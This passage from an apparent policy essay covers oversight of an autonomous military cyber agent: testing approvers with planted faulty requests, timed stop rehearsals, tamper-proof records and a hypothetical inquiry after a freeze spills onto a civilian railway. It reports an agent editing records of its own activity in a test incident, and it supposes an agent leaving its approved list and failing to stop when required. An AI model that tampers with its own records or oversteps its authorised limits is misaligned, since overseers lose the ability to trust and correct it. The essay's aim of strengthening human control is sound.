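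An approver who catches all 30 faulty requests planted in a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If an approver misses a share *p* of faulty requests, the chance of catching all of *n* planted ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 planted requests and a miss rate of 10 per cent, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. With a miss rate of 9 per cent, it is about 6 per cent.

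The upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, an approver would have to catch 299 planted faults in a row. If the approver misses one, the test needs 473 faults in total.

An officer who handles 40 requests a shift, one in 50 of them planted, would need about 375 shifts to see 300 planted requests. Ten officers could reach that total in 38 shifts each, but their average could hide one careless officer. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real faults. Three hundred requests with the wrong machine name would not show whether an officer notices a wrong duration.

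Ministers make too few of these decisions for such statistics to be informative. A more useful check is to have them explain a practice request to an official who has read the whole file.

The railway authorisation requires that the duty officer be able to stop the agent within one minute, so rehearsed stops can be tested against that limit. The command should rehearse them at night and with its main link down, timing each stop from the order to the agent's last action. By the same formula, 59 successes in a row would show that fewer than 5 per cent of stops fail. Someone should also check that the agent stopped in a safe state.

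If approvers do badly in the tests, the command should first change their working conditions, for example by cutting the number of requests. If that does not help, it should narrow what the agent may do. Replacing an approver makes sense only if other officers do better with the same requests. The command should repeat the tests whenever the agent or the display changes significantly.

### Records and inspection

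After an operation, an inspector needs to see what the approver saw, so the record should keep the request exactly as it appeared on the screen, the evidence behind it and the version of the agent. It should also show when the approver opened the request, what they answered and why, and who objected. It should include what the agent did, because that may differ from the approved request. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a request again if its details change after review.

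The agent must not be able to edit these records, as an agent did with records of its own earlier activity in the AI Security Institute's test incident. The command should not hold the only copy, because it has a reason to get rid of records that embarrass it. An agent that does not communicate while in an adversary's network leaves only a partial record, and officials should count that against using such an agent again.

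Staff should report damage and near misses, including faulty requests that somebody refused and operations that took too long to stop. They will do this only if honest reports do not usually lead to punishment. If Congress enacts the Senate's proposal for a repository of failures and near misses, and the repository covers cyber agents, these reports could go there.

Secrecy makes outside inspection harder. DiNapoli cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box". A notice to Congress within 48 hours can reveal that an operation took place, but little about how carefully anyone approved it.

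Inspectors with security clearance could review a random sample of approvals, including those for operations that succeeded. An inquiry that looks only at operations that went wrong will miss an officer who approves every request and has been lucky. The inspectors should also plant some of the deliberately faulty requests used to test whether officers check what they approve, because a command that writes its own tests may make them easy.

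For secret systems, the closest equivalent to Green's public approval would be a legislative committee that examines the test results before a force uses the agent. The force could publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals and failed stops without naming any targets. It might reasonably keep the miss rate for planted requests secret, since an adversary could use that rate to judge how easy the approvers are to fool.

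### If the freeze reaches the civilian railway

Suppose the freeze starts at 01:20, and at 03:00 the civilian rail operator loses its bookings too. It cancels 60 trains, and a hospital delivery arrives a day late. A domestic inquiry then has to work out which of several people decided what.

These people include the ministers, the commander, the planners who drew up the limits, and the engineer who tested whether the agent kept to them. Investigators should ask what each person knew or should have found out, and whether that person could have changed the result.

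| What the records show | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|
| The list included a server that the railway shared, and a routine check would have revealed this | The planners, and the commander who certified the list |
| The file warned that the railway shared the server | The ministers who approved the freeze anyway, and the commander who confirmed it |
| The agent left the approved list, and nothing outside the agent could block it | The engineer, if the tests were poor; otherwise whoever knew of the risk and accepted it |
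| News of the flooded town reached the commander at 01:10 | The commander |
| Civilian bookings failed at 03:00, the agent did not end the freeze as required, and the duty officer stopped it at 03:25 | The engineer for the agent's failure; for the delay, the duty officer, or the commander if the officer had too many alerts to watch |
| The commander's only evidence was the agent's own summary | Those who designed the approval process, and the commander for accepting it |

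Several people can be fully responsible for the same harm, though not all of them will deserve punishment.

Green's warning about blame applies most strongly to the duty officer, who was the last person able to prevent the harm and is probably the most junior. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors overseeing AI, notes that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence. If the officer was watching forty alerts and the stop command took ten minutes to work, investigators should first look at who set the staffing level and who last tested the command.

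If the records are missing, the commander should answer for their absence, unless the ministers knowingly approved an agent that could not keep them. Otherwise, a commander could avoid blame by losing the records.
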